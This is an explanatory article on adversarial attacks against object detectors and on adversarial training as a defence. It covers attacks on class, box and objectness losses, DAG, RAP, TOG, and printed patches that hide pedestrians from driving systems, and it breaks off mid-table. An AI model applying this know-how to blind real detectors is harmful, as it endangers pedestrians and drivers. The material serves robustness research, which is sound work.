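# Attacks on the classification and box-regression losses of object detectors, and their use in adversarial training

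## How a detector is trained and how it can be attacked

An object detector finds the objects in an image, names each one and draws a rectangle around it. Self-driving cars and video surveillance depend on detectors. Most modern detectors are neural networks, and as with other networks that process images, an attacker who knows the network can ruin its output with pixel changes too small to notice. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked a standard detector this way, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector's score on a common benchmark fell from 80.4 out of 100 to 0.1.

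The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network on the results. This is fairly straightforward for a classifier, which only names what is in an image. A detector is trained on at least two separate losses, one for wrong labels and one for badly placed bounding boxes, so the developer has to choose whether to attack one or both.

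### One image through a detector

Many of the robustness experiments use SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector). The smaller version described in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) takes an image of 300 by 300 pixels. A backbone, the feature-extracting part that all later outputs share, turns the image into several grids of features, some fine and some coarse. Each grid cell has four or six candidate boxes, which are rectangles of preset shape, for a total of 8,732. For each candidate box, the network computes one score per class and four offsets that move and stretch the box. With 20 object classes and one class for background, that makes 25 numbers per box and 218,300 per image.

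The offsets are relative to the preset box. If that box has centre $(d_x, d_y)$, width $d_w$ and height $d_h$, and the network outputs $(l_x, l_y, l_w, l_h)$, the predicted box has centre $(d_x + d_w l_x,\ d_y + d_h l_y)$, width $d_w e^{l_w}$ and height $d_h e^{l_h}$. For example, an $l_x$ of 0.1 moves the centre of a 100-pixel-wide box horizontally by 10 pixels.

Detectors compare boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a fifth of its width lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.67, and shifting it by a third lowers the IoU to 0.5.

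Almost all of SSD's 8,732 boxes are useless, and many of the rest are duplicates. SSD first discards every score below 0.01. Non-maximum suppression then handles each class separately. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds 0.45, and repeats with the best remaining box. SSD keeps at most 200 detections per image. Because suppression depends on both scores and positions, an attack on either can change the final detections. For instance, an attack that reduces the overlap between two duplicates can cause both to be kept.

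Two-stage detectors select candidate boxes before assigning them classes. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over roughly 2,400 positions and rates nine preset boxes at each as object or not object. The best-rated boxes, as few as 300 per image, go to a second stage, which gives each one a class and adjusts its edges.

### Scoring the result

Papers report mean average precision, or mAP. Suppose a test set contains two dogs, and a detector reports three dog boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The boxes at 0.9 and 0.6 each overlap a different dog by more than 0.5, so they count as correct, while the box at 0.8 surrounds a bush. Go down the list and note the precision, meaning the share of boxes so far that are correct, each time a new dog turns up. It is 1/1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second. The average precision for dogs is the mean of these,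 0.83, and mAP is the mean over all classes, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. (Benchmarks differ a little in how they interpolate between the points.)

An attack on the image can reduce average precision to 0.5 by pushing the score of the second dog's box below the cutoff. It can also do so by leaving the score unchanged and moving the box until its overlap is 0.4, so average precision alone doesn't distinguish the two errors.

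The measure also misses some errors. A box attack that cuts an overlap from 0.9 to 0.6 does not lower mAP at the usual threshold. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, note that the organisers of the benchmark behind that threshold set it low on purpose, to allow for inaccuracies in the boxes drawn by human labellers. Redmon and Farhadi also complain that only the ranking within each class matters, so a detector can add many low-scoring false boxes without losing any mAP.

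Most test images come from two datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. PASCAL VOC, described in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010), has 20 object classes. Robustness papers usually train on 16,551 of its images and test on 4,952 others. MS-COCO, introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), is larger, with 328,000 images, and has 7.7 labelled objects per image compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Detection work uses 80 of its categories.

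### Two layouts for the training loss

Before it can compute a loss, SSD has to settle which candidate boxes answer for which objects. A preset box is positive if it overlaps a labelled object by more than 0.5, or if it is the best match that the object has. All others are negative. With $N$ positive boxes, the total loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{cls} + \alpha L_{box}\right), \qquad L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in pos} \log p_i(u_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \in neg} \log p_i(0).$$

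Here $p_i(u_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of box $i$, and class 0 is background. A box on a dog adds 0.1 to the sum when the dog probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Negatives would otherwise dominate the sum, so SSD keeps only those with the highest loss, at most three for every positive.

The box loss is computed only for positive boxes, since a patch of background has no correct rectangle. For each of the four offsets, let $z$ be the difference between the predicted and correct values. The loss adds $0.5z^2$ when $|z|<1$ and $|z|-0.5$ otherwise. Girshick (2015) chose this function in *Fast R-CNN* because it is less sensitive to outliers than squared error.

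Girshick's detector became the second stage of Faster R-CNN, and its loss for a single candidate box follows the same pattern:

$$L = -\log p(u) + \lambda\,[u \ge 1]\,L_{box}.$$

The bracket equals 1 for a real object and 0 for background. In both SSD and this second stage, then, background competes with dog and bicycle inside one set of probabilities that sum to one, and the classification loss covers the question of whether anything is there at all. (The first stage of Faster R-CNN has a classification loss and a box loss of its own, with only two classes, object and not object.)

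YOLO, a family of fast one-stage detectors, splits the question in two. The original version, from Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divides the image into a grid and predicts for each candidate box a confidence that it holds an object, which later papers call objectness. Separately it predicts class probabilities on the assumption that an object is present. In outline the loss is

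$$L = \lambda_{coord} L_{box} + L_{obj} + \lambda_{noobj} L_{noobj} + L_{cls}.$$

$L_{obj}$ penalises low confidence where there is an object, and $L_{noobj}$ penalises high confidence where there is none. $L_{cls}$ applies only where an object is present. In YOLOv3, a candidate box with no object assigned to it can add to the objectness term but not to the class or box terms (Redmon and Farhadi). *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) also divides the YOLOv4 loss into objectness, box and class terms.

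At test time, the original YOLO multiplies a box's class probability by its confidence. A box with a dog probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.02 scores only 0.019, so it is effectively discarded. An attacker can therefore hide the dog by lowering the confidence, without changing the class prediction. In SSD, the attacker has to use the classification loss instead. Only some YOLO versions separate the two scores. YOLOv8, from 2023, no longer has a separate objectness branch, as *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) notes.

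### Attacks within a budget

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images. A gradient attack instead adjusts an image's pixels to raise the loss, with the weights held fixed. The budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value, so every entry of $x' - x$ must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ is the attacked one.

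The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss; $\theta$ is the weights and $y$ is the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the method is effective. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the cap on the change to each input stays the same. A 300 by 300 colour image has 270,000 inputs.

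Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. Some claims of robustness have failed when other researchers changed the step size $\alpha$ (unrelated to the weight in SSD's loss).

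Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which looks for the weights that keep even this worst loss low on average. In practice, the developer runs FGSM or PGD on each batch of images, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones, and takes a normal training step. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, which cut a network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits.

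Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the method depends on PGD coming close. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist, but gradient methods would be unlikely to find it. For image classifiers, this was enough to treat the worst perturbation as something developers can approximate and use in training.

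### Several losses and many objects

In a classifier, one image has one label and one loss, and a high enough loss means a wrong answer. Carrying the min-max formula over to detection looks easy. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, describe a detector as two tasks on a shared backbone, with a training loss that adds the classification loss to the box loss. One could put that sum in place of $L$ and go on as before. But the sum has parts, and as Li and colleagues observe, an attacker can just as well maximise one part alone. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, define the two single-loss attacks formally:

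$$A_{cls}(x) = \arg\max_{x'} L_{cls}(x'), \qquad A_{box}(x) = \arg\max_{x'} L_{box}(x'),$$

both over images $x'$ within the budget. Choi and Tian add a third, which maximises the objectness loss. The FGSM and PGD updates stay the same in every case, and only the loss inside the gradient changes.

These attacks need not agree on which perturbation is worst. Take an image of a dog and a bicycle and three possible perturbations, with invented figures for how far each one raises the losses:

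| Perturbation | Classification loss | Box loss | Sum | Sum with box loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog scored as a cat | +4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both boxes displaced | 0 | +3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Some of each | +2.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

A class attack would pick the top row and a box attack the middle one. An attack on the plain sum would pick the bottom row, but doubling the weight on the box loss would make it pick the middle row. Detectors use such weights, but their designers chose them to make training work, and they don't measure how much harm an error does. Liu and colleagues set SSD's weight to 1 by cross-validation. Ren and colleagues used 10 in the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which roughly balances two terms averaged over different counts. The original YOLO multiplies its box term by 5 and its no-object term by 0.5, partly to stop the many empty cells from overwhelming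 the few that contain objects.

The number of objects causes a separate difficulty because a logarithmic loss has no upper bound, so an attack can keep raising the loss on an object that the detector already misses. Lowering a missed dog's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the classification loss without changing the output, while lowering the probabilities of two other objects from 0.6 to 0.3 adds only 1.4 in total but may remove two detections. The perturbation with the highest loss can therefore differ from the one that reduces mAP the most, and the difference can be larger in a crowded MS-COCO scene than in a PASCAL VOC photograph with two objects.

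A developer who uses adversarial training has to decide which loss the training attack should raise: classification, box, objectness, whichever does more harm on the image at hand, or all of them together. The choice would not matter if training could bring the total loss close to zero for every perturbation in the budget, because no term is negative and a tiny total would mean that every term is tiny. Detectors are far from that point. When Li and colleagues compared training methods on PASCAL VOC, an attack on classification still cut every adversarially trained detector's score to less than half of its score on clean images. With this much loss remaining, the choice of training attack may well affect which errors the finished detector resists.

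## Attacks on the classification branch, the box branch or both

After the backbone, a detector splits into one branch for class scores and another for box offsets. Attacks first targeted the scores, beginning with dense adversary generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* and which ignores box positions. Robust adversarial perturbation (RAP), introduced a year later, adds a loss term for the boxes. Both attacks minimise custom losses instead of maximising the detector's training loss, and later papers on robust detectors use both as tests.

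### Dense adversary generation

DAG treats detection as many classification problems at once, one per candidate box. Xie and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, whose first stage, the proposal network, supplies these boxes.

The attack starts by giving every candidate box a wrong label. For each image the attacker draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class stays in place, so all the dog boxes in one photograph might get the label "train" and all the bicycle boxes "person". Let $l_n$ be the correct label of box $n$, $l'_n$ the wrong one, and $f_c(x,n)$ the raw score for class $c$, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The loss is

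$$L(x) = \sum_n \big[\, f_{l_n}(x,n) - f_{l'_n}(x,n) \,\big].$$

Each term is the score of the correct class minus the score of the assigned wrong class. Minimising the sum lowers the correct classes' scores and raises those of the wrong classes.

At every iteration $m$, the attack looks only at the active set $T_m$, meaning the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly, and adds up their gradients:

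$$r_m = \sum_{n \in T_m} \big[\, \nabla_x f_{l'_n}(x_m,n) - \nabla_x f_{l_n}(x_m,n) \,\big].$$

Plain loss maximisation can keep raising the loss of an object that the detector already misses. The score differences that DAG sums are also unbounded, but DAG avoids this problem by dropping a box from the sum as soon as its label is wrong.

The attack then rescales the result so that its largest entry is $\gamma = 0.5$, and adds it to the image:

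$$r'_m = \frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m.$$

Each iteration changes the most affected pixel value by 0.5 on the 0–255 scale and the others in proportion, whereas PGD's sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations.

A toy example with three pixel values and three candidate boxes shows the steps. Boxes A and B hold dogs, and box C holds a bicycle. The correct class leads the assigned wrong class by 0.8 in A, 1.5 in B and 2.4 in C, and all other classes score too low to matter. Raising the first, second and third pixel values separately by one unit reduces the lead by 2, 0 and 2 in A, by 1, 2 and 0 in B, and by 1, 0 and −2 in C, respectively. A and C conflict over the third pixel value, because raising it reduces A's lead but increases C's.

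In the first iteration, all three boxes are active. Their rows sum to (4, 2, 0), and scaling this vector so that its largest entry is 0.5 gives the step (0.5, 0.25, 0). A's lead falls by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, to −0.2, so the detector now mislabels A. B's lead falls to 0.5 and C's to 1.9.

In the second iteration only B and C are active. Their rows add up to (2, 2, −2), which scales to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). B's lead falls by 1.5 to −1.0, and C's by 1.5 to 0.4. A's lead stays at −0.2, since the effects of the first and third pixel values cancel. Two more iterations finish the attack:

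| Lead of the correct class | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Box B | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
| Box C | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.85 | −0.35 |

The third step targets only C, but as a side effect it makes the detector classify A correctly again, so A returns to the active set and needs a step of its own. Such conflicts are presumably common with hundreds of boxes, but they rarely make the attack fail. Xie and colleagues' attack took an average of 41 iterations for Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone and 47 with the smaller ZF backbone, and fewer than 1% of images still had active boxes at the iteration limit.

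DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. In principle, 150 steps of 0.5 could change a pixel value by 75, but 41 steps can change it by at most about 21, and most pixels change far less. The root-mean-square change per pixel was between 0.4 and 0.7 on a 0–255 scale.

"Dense" refers to the number of candidate boxes. The attack only guarantees errors on the boxes in its own set, and when the pixels change, the proposal network outputs a different set, which the second stage may still classify correctly. Attacking every possible box isn't feasible, since their number grows with the square of the number of pixels. Xie and colleagues instead raised the overlap threshold that the proposal network uses to remove duplicates from the default 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of boxes per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Most plausible boxes then lie within a few pixels of one under attack,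 and an error on one box tends to spread to its neighbours. The attack excludes background boxes and uses only those that overlap an object by more than 0.1 and have a confidence above 0.1 for its class. The attack grew stronger as the threshold rose, but it also needed more iterations.

On the 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images, DAG cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG from 72.07 to 3.36. None of the four detectors attacked kept an mAP above 6. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their arrangement. The same detector then scored 71.97, almost its original mAP, so the damage comes from the arrangement of the changes.

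### RAP and the shape of the box

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, objected that such attacks disturb only the labels and depend on details of the detector's final stage. Their attack, RAP, targets the proposal network instead. Many two-stage detectors use a standard proposal network, so an attacker may be able to damage a detector without knowing its second stage.

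RAP works on positive candidate boxes, which overlap some object by more than 0.1 and have a confidence $s_j$ above 0.4. Its loss has a label term and a shape term, and the attack minimises their sum:

$$L_{label} = \sum_{j \in pos} \log s_j, \qquad L_{shape} = \sum_{j \in pos} \;\sum_{k \in \{x,y,w,h\}} (\Delta_{j,k} - \tau)^2.$$

The label term lowers the confidence that the box holds any object. In the shape term, $\Delta_{j,x}$ to $\Delta_{j,h}$ are the four predicted offsets and $\tau$ is a false target, which Li, Tian and colleagues set to 100,000. Real offsets are far smaller, so the target serves only to set the direction of change, and the attack pushes every box right and down and enlarges it.

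The paper does not discuss how the size of $\tau$ affects the balance between the two loss terms. The derivative of the shape term with respect to an offset is $2(\Delta - \tau)$, or about −200,000, while the derivative of the label term with respect to a confidence is $1/s$, which lies between 1 and 2.5. The published loss adds the terms without weights, and the attack then normalises the combined gradient. The shape term therefore determines nearly the whole direction of each step, unless confidences are vastly more sensitive to the pixels than offsets are. If the code follows the formula, RAP is close to a pure box attack on the proposal network. The experiments always use both terms together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

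Each iteration subtracts the gradient, scaled to a Euclidean length of 30. The attack stops when no positive boxes remain, when it reaches 210 iterations, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of image quality) drops below 30 decibels. That limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change in pixel values of about 8 levels out of 255.

On 3,000 MS-COCO images, RAP lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG from 59.2 to 5.1, and from 47.3 to 3.1 when a correct box needs an overlap of 0.7. Detectors with deeper backbones lost slightly less, and with a 152-layer ResNet the score fell from 64.8 to 17.3. Random noise lowered every detector's score by less than one point. Li, Tian and colleagues also tested the perturbations on R-FCN, a two-stage detector that they had not used to compute them. The best single perturbation lowered its score from 60.1 to 52.0, and a half-strength sum of perturbations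 from five proposal networks lowered it to 47.0. These losses are substantial, but much smaller than those RAP causes when the attacker knows the network.

### Sorting attacks by the loss they use

Zhang and Wang sorted eight early attacks by which losses they use and how. A targeted attack pushes an output towards a chosen wrong value, while a non-targeted attack only pushes it away from the correct one. The eight are DAG, RAP, ShapeShifter, DFool, PhyAttack, DPatch, BPatch and an attack Zhang and Wang label Transfer. ShapeShifter, DFool and PhyAttack fool detectors with altered physical objects such as stop signs, and DPatch and BPatch confine the changes to a patch of the image.

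| Attack | Use of the classification loss | Use of the box loss |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Targeted | None |
| DFool, PhyAttack | Non-targeted | None |
| DAG, Transfer | Targeted and non-targeted | None |
| DPatch | Targeted | Targeted |
| RAP | Non-targeted | Targeted |
| BPatch | Non-targeted | Non-targeted |

DAG is both targeted and untargeted because it raises the score of a chosen wrong class while lowering the score of the correct one. RAP's box term is targeted because it pushes the predicted box offsets toward chosen values $\tau$.

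All eight attacks use the classification loss, and none uses the box loss alone. Zhang and Wang filled that gap with a box attack of their own. Their table also has no column for objectness, which Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list as a third part of the training loss. The omission blurs RAP's position. Its label term lowers an object-or-not score, so it has more in common with an objectness attack on YOLO than with DAG's swapping of class labels. (Nguyen and colleagues also sort attacks by the error they produce, such as a missing object.)

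### Why an attack on one branch harms the other

DAG uses only the classification loss and a box attack uses only the box loss, but each degrades both the detector's class predictions and its boxes. Zhang and Wang give two reasons for this.

One is the shared backbone. A perturbation reaches the class scores and the box offsets through the same features, so a change that corrupts the features can spoil both. How much harm crosses over depends on how far the gradients of the two losses agree. For a small one-step class attack, the box loss changes by roughly

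$$\Delta L_{box} \approx \epsilon \sum_i \frac{\partial L_{box}}{\partial x_i}\; \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L_{cls}}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

Suppose the classification and box gradients have the same sign for 60% of the pixel values, and all entries of the box gradient have the same size. A classification attack then raises the box loss through those 60% and lowers it through the other 40%, so to first order it raises that loss by a fifth as much as a box attack would. At 50% agreement, this effect is zero. Zhang and Wang compared the two gradients and found them partly aligned.

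An experiment by Xie and colleagues also points to the backbone. They attacked Faster R-CNN with perturbations made for a segmentation network, which labels every pixel and predicts no boxes. On 687 PASCAL VOC images, perturbations from a segmentation network with a VGG backbone cut the mAP of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 68.88 to 56.33. Perturbations from another Faster R-CNN, with a ZF backbone, cut it only to 66.63. Sharing a backbone design therefore mattered more than sharing a task. These networks were trained separately, whereas the two branches of one detector share the same backbone weights, so attacks should transfer more strongly between the branches.

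Non-maximum suppression is the other reason, since it uses both scores and positions to remove duplicates. Suppose a well-placed box on a dog has a score of 0.9 and a poorly placed box on the same dog has 0.7. If a class attack lowers the first score to 0.6, suppression keeps the poorly placed box and deletes the good one, so the final box is in the wrong place even though the attack moved neither box. Conversely, a box attack can make the detector miss an object without changing its score. If two dogs stand side by side and the attack shifts the lower-scoring dog's box far enough over the other dog's box, suppression deletes the shifted box as a duplicate.

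Zhang and Wang separated the first effect from the second by measuring a standard SSD detector before suppression. For candidate boxes whose preset positions overlapped an object by more than 0.5, they recorded the share with the correct class and the average overlap between predicted and true boxes. They then attacked the images with a single step at a budget of 8. The class attack and the box attack each lowered both measures. Suppression had not yet run, so the shared backbone is the likely cause. The measurement covers only one detector and one-step attacks, so it shows that attacking one branch can harm the other, but not how large the effect would be in other designs.

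Some newer transformer-based detectors don't use non-maximum suppression, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but scores and positions can still affect each other in the loss. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found this problem in DINO, a transformer detector. They used gradient attacks to repair detectors with backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger in the image. To compute its loss, DINO pairs each labelled object with one prediction, based on both class score and position. An attack that changes the class scores can change the pairing, so the next gradient step may work on a different prediction. The repairs worked better when Dunnett and colleagues replaced this rule with one based only on overlap.

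### Is an attack on the boxes alone weaker?

On an undefended SSD, a box attack is about as destructive as the other attacks. Zhang and Wang's standard detector scored 72.1 mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images. At a perturbation budget of 8, the class attack reduced this to 1.5 and the box attack to 0.0. Their versions of DAG and RAP, which use sign steps and so differ from the originals, reduced it to 0.3 and 6.6 respectively. A box attack can reduce mAP to zero even when the detector still finds objects, because a displaced box counts as both a false detection and a missed object. The attack also damages the classification scores through the shared backbone.

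Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, got the opposite result with printed patches meant to hide pedestrians from cars. A patch trained only to reduce the overlap between predicted and true boxes failed on every image. The overlap fell to about 0.6, and the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to keep reporting the person. Of nine earlier patch attacks that Cao and colleagues list, only one includes overlap in its loss, and the rest optimise scores.

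The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the attackers had very different freedom. Zhang and Wang computed a new perturbation for each image and could alter every pixel slightly. A patch is one fixed pattern that has to work on many images, and it covers only part of the person. Cao and colleagues also used a much stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if no predicted box touches some pedestrian. But an overlap of 0.6 would count as a correct detection even under the ordinary mAP threshold, so the strict test alone doesn't explain the failure. An attack on position alone seems to be weak when the attacker is this constrained.

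Position still helps when an attacker combines it with the scores. Cao and colleagues then minimised the product of objectness, class score and overlap, which worked better than every version that left out one or both of the scores. In a road test at about 7 km/h, their full method, which also pads the training images to make people look smaller, hid a pedestrian for 69 consecutive video frames, compared with 12 for the best of three earlier patches. *Attack Anything* (2024) describes an attack that changes only the background and uses a similar combination. Its loss adds an objectness term to a box term, which multiplies the sum of each box's width and height by the box's confidence. Lowering the confidence reduces the box term just as shrinking the box does, so the attack only partly targets the box.

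How strong a box attack appears also depends on the measure. Cao and colleagues argue that mAP exaggerates the damage, since a car would still brake for a pedestrian whose box covers only the upper body. Their own comparison includes a case where mAP gets the order of two patches wrong by their standard. On the detector YOLOv3, the patch from an earlier attack called T-SEA left an mAP of 32.2 and hid a pedestrian completely in 36.2% of images. Another, CAP, left a much higher mAP of 54.6 but hid a pedestrian in 46.6%. (A random patch scored 17.0% on the same test.)

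*ShrinkBox* (2025) gives a reason to worry about the opposite error. It describes a backdoor that makes a detector draw its boxes too small. After attackers tampered with 4% of the training data, the trigger worked 96% of the time on a YOLOv9 model. mAP did not fall, but the average error of a system that estimates distances from the detections rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. mAP can stay the same because a box shrunk to three-quarters of its width and height, and still inside the original, has an overlap of 0.56 and counts as correct. But a system that estimates distance from apparent height would place a pedestrian 20 metres away instead of 15. The fault in *ShrinkBox* comes from training, so it remains open whether a small perturbation at test time could shrink boxes as cleanly.

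Many attacks raise the classification and box losses together. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defends against PGD on the sum of the two. Despite its title, *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) also follows the gradient of the total loss, including objectness, and uses the boxes only to determine which pixels may change. Its attack reduced the largest YOLOv8 model from 40.02 to 0.05 mAP on MS-COCO, and Faster R-CNN from 27.90 to 0.10, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the box loss.

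An attack that maximises the total loss can raise one term more than the other. Dunnett and colleagues measured each term's contribution when they maximised the total loss within the area of one object. In FCOS and YOLOv5, whose heads have separate branches for class and position, most of the increase came from the classification term. In DINO the increase was more even, which they attributed to the attention layers that its two tasks share. The detectors had planted backdoors, so the proportions may differ in ordinary detectors. If they don't, a developer who trains FCOS or YOLOv5 on total-loss attacks is training mostly on classification attacks.

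## Attacks that make objects vanish, appear or change label

Class and box attacks raise a loss without controlling which errors result. Often, though, an attacker wants a particular error, such as a camera missing an intruder or a car braking for an obstacle that isn't there. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", presents attacks for three such goals. Vanishing makes the detector report nothing, fabrication makes it report objects that don't exist, and mislabeling changes the classes but leaves the boxes in place. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changes some of the formulas and tests more detectors.

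### Steering the detector towards a false output

Like other gradient attacks, TOG adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone, but it swaps the correct labels for a list $O^*$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L^*(x'_t, O^*)\big)\Big).$$

Apart from the minus sign, this is the PGD update. PGD climbs a loss measured against the truth, while TOG usually descends a loss measured against a falsehood. The attack starts from the clean image and stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of steps. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues make these choices, with $L$ as the detector's ordinary training loss:

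| Goal | List $O^*$ | Loss $L^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Empty | $L$ |
| Fabrication | The detector's own output on the clean image | $-L$ |
| Mislabeling | The same output with wrong labels | $L$ |

Descending $-L$ is the same as climbing $L$, so fabrication moves the detector's output away from its output on the clean image without specifying which false objects should appear. For mislabeling, the attacker can pick any wrong label. Chow and colleagues use either the class with the second-highest probability on the clean image or the class with the lowest. None of the three attacks requires human labels, because the attacker can use the detector's output on the clean image instead.

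### What each goal does to a single box

Suppose a YOLOv3 candidate box around a dog has an objectness $C$ of 0.9 and class probabilities of 0.95 for dog, 0.10 for cat and 0.001 for boat. The probabilities need not add up to 1 because YOLOv3 scores every class separately. The box's final score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Another candidate box, on empty grass, has an objectness of 0.01.

In a vanishing attack, the list is empty, so no candidate box is responsible for an object. The box term, the class term and the term that penalises low objectness on real objects all drop out of the loss. The remaining term penalises objectness where there is no object. It is $-\log(1-C)$ for each box, where $C$ is the box's objectness. For the dog box this is 2.30. The attack reduces the penalty by lowering $C$. When $C$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 and the final score is 0.095, although the box still has a dog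 probability of 0.95.

A vanishing attack also uses its budget efficiently. The derivative of $-\log(1-C)$ with respect to the raw output that a logistic function turns into $C$ is $C$ itself. Other things being equal, the dog box therefore contributes 90 times as much to the gradient as the grass box, and its contribution shrinks as its objectness falls. Unlike an attack that maximises an unbounded loss, a vanishing attack minimises a loss that cannot go below zero, so it moves on to the boxes whose objectness is still high.

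An attack that mislabels the dog as a cat works through the class term. The list still has an object in this place, so the objectness should be 1, and its penalty is only $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$. The dog probability should now be 0, which adds $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$ to the class term, and the cat probability should be 1, which adds $-\log 0.10 = 2.30$. Lowering the sum pushes the dog probability down and the cat probability up, while the other terms hold the objectness and the position roughly where they were. If the dog probability falls to 0.05 and the cat probability rises to 0.90, the box scores 0.81 as a cat, almost as much as it did as a dog. With boat as the target, the class term starts at 10.0 instead of 5.3.

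The effect of a fabrication attack depends on which paper's formula the attacker uses. The *TOG* version raises the whole loss, measured against the clean output. The grass box isn't on the list, so its penalty is $-\log(1-0.01) = 0.01$, and raising that to 2.30 lifts its objectness to 0.9. The detector may then report an object on the grass. The dog box is on the list, so its penalty is $-\log C$, and raising that lowers its objectness. The attack can therefore hide the real dog as well as create false objects. It should usually add more objects than it removes, since YOLOv3 has 10,647 candidate boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels and nearly all of them are empty.

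In *Understanding Object Detection*, Chow and colleagues instead raise only the objectness loss, computed against an empty list of objects. This reverses the sign of the vanishing attack, so it increases the objectness of both the dog box and the grass box.

| Attack | Objectness of the dog box | Class of the dog box | Objectness of the grass box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Down | Not targeted | Down |
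| Fabrication, *TOG* | Down | Away from dog | Up |
| Fabrication, *Understanding Object Detection* | Up | Not targeted | Up |
| Mislabeling | Slightly up | From dog to cat | Slightly down |

The papers also define the vanishing attack differently, but the two definitions are equivalent for YOLOv3. *TOG* lowers the whole loss, while *Understanding Object Detection* lowers only the objectness loss. With an empty list of objects, the whole loss contains only the objectness term. In tests on the same YOLOv3 model, the two versions reduced mAP to similar values, 0.31 and 0.32.

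### Results on YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN

Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and ten steps of 0.008. A pixel can reach the edge of this budget in four steps. The *TOG* results, in mAP, cover two YOLOv3 models with different backbones and two SSD models with different input sizes:

| Detector and test set | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling, most likely | Mislabeling, least likely |
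|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
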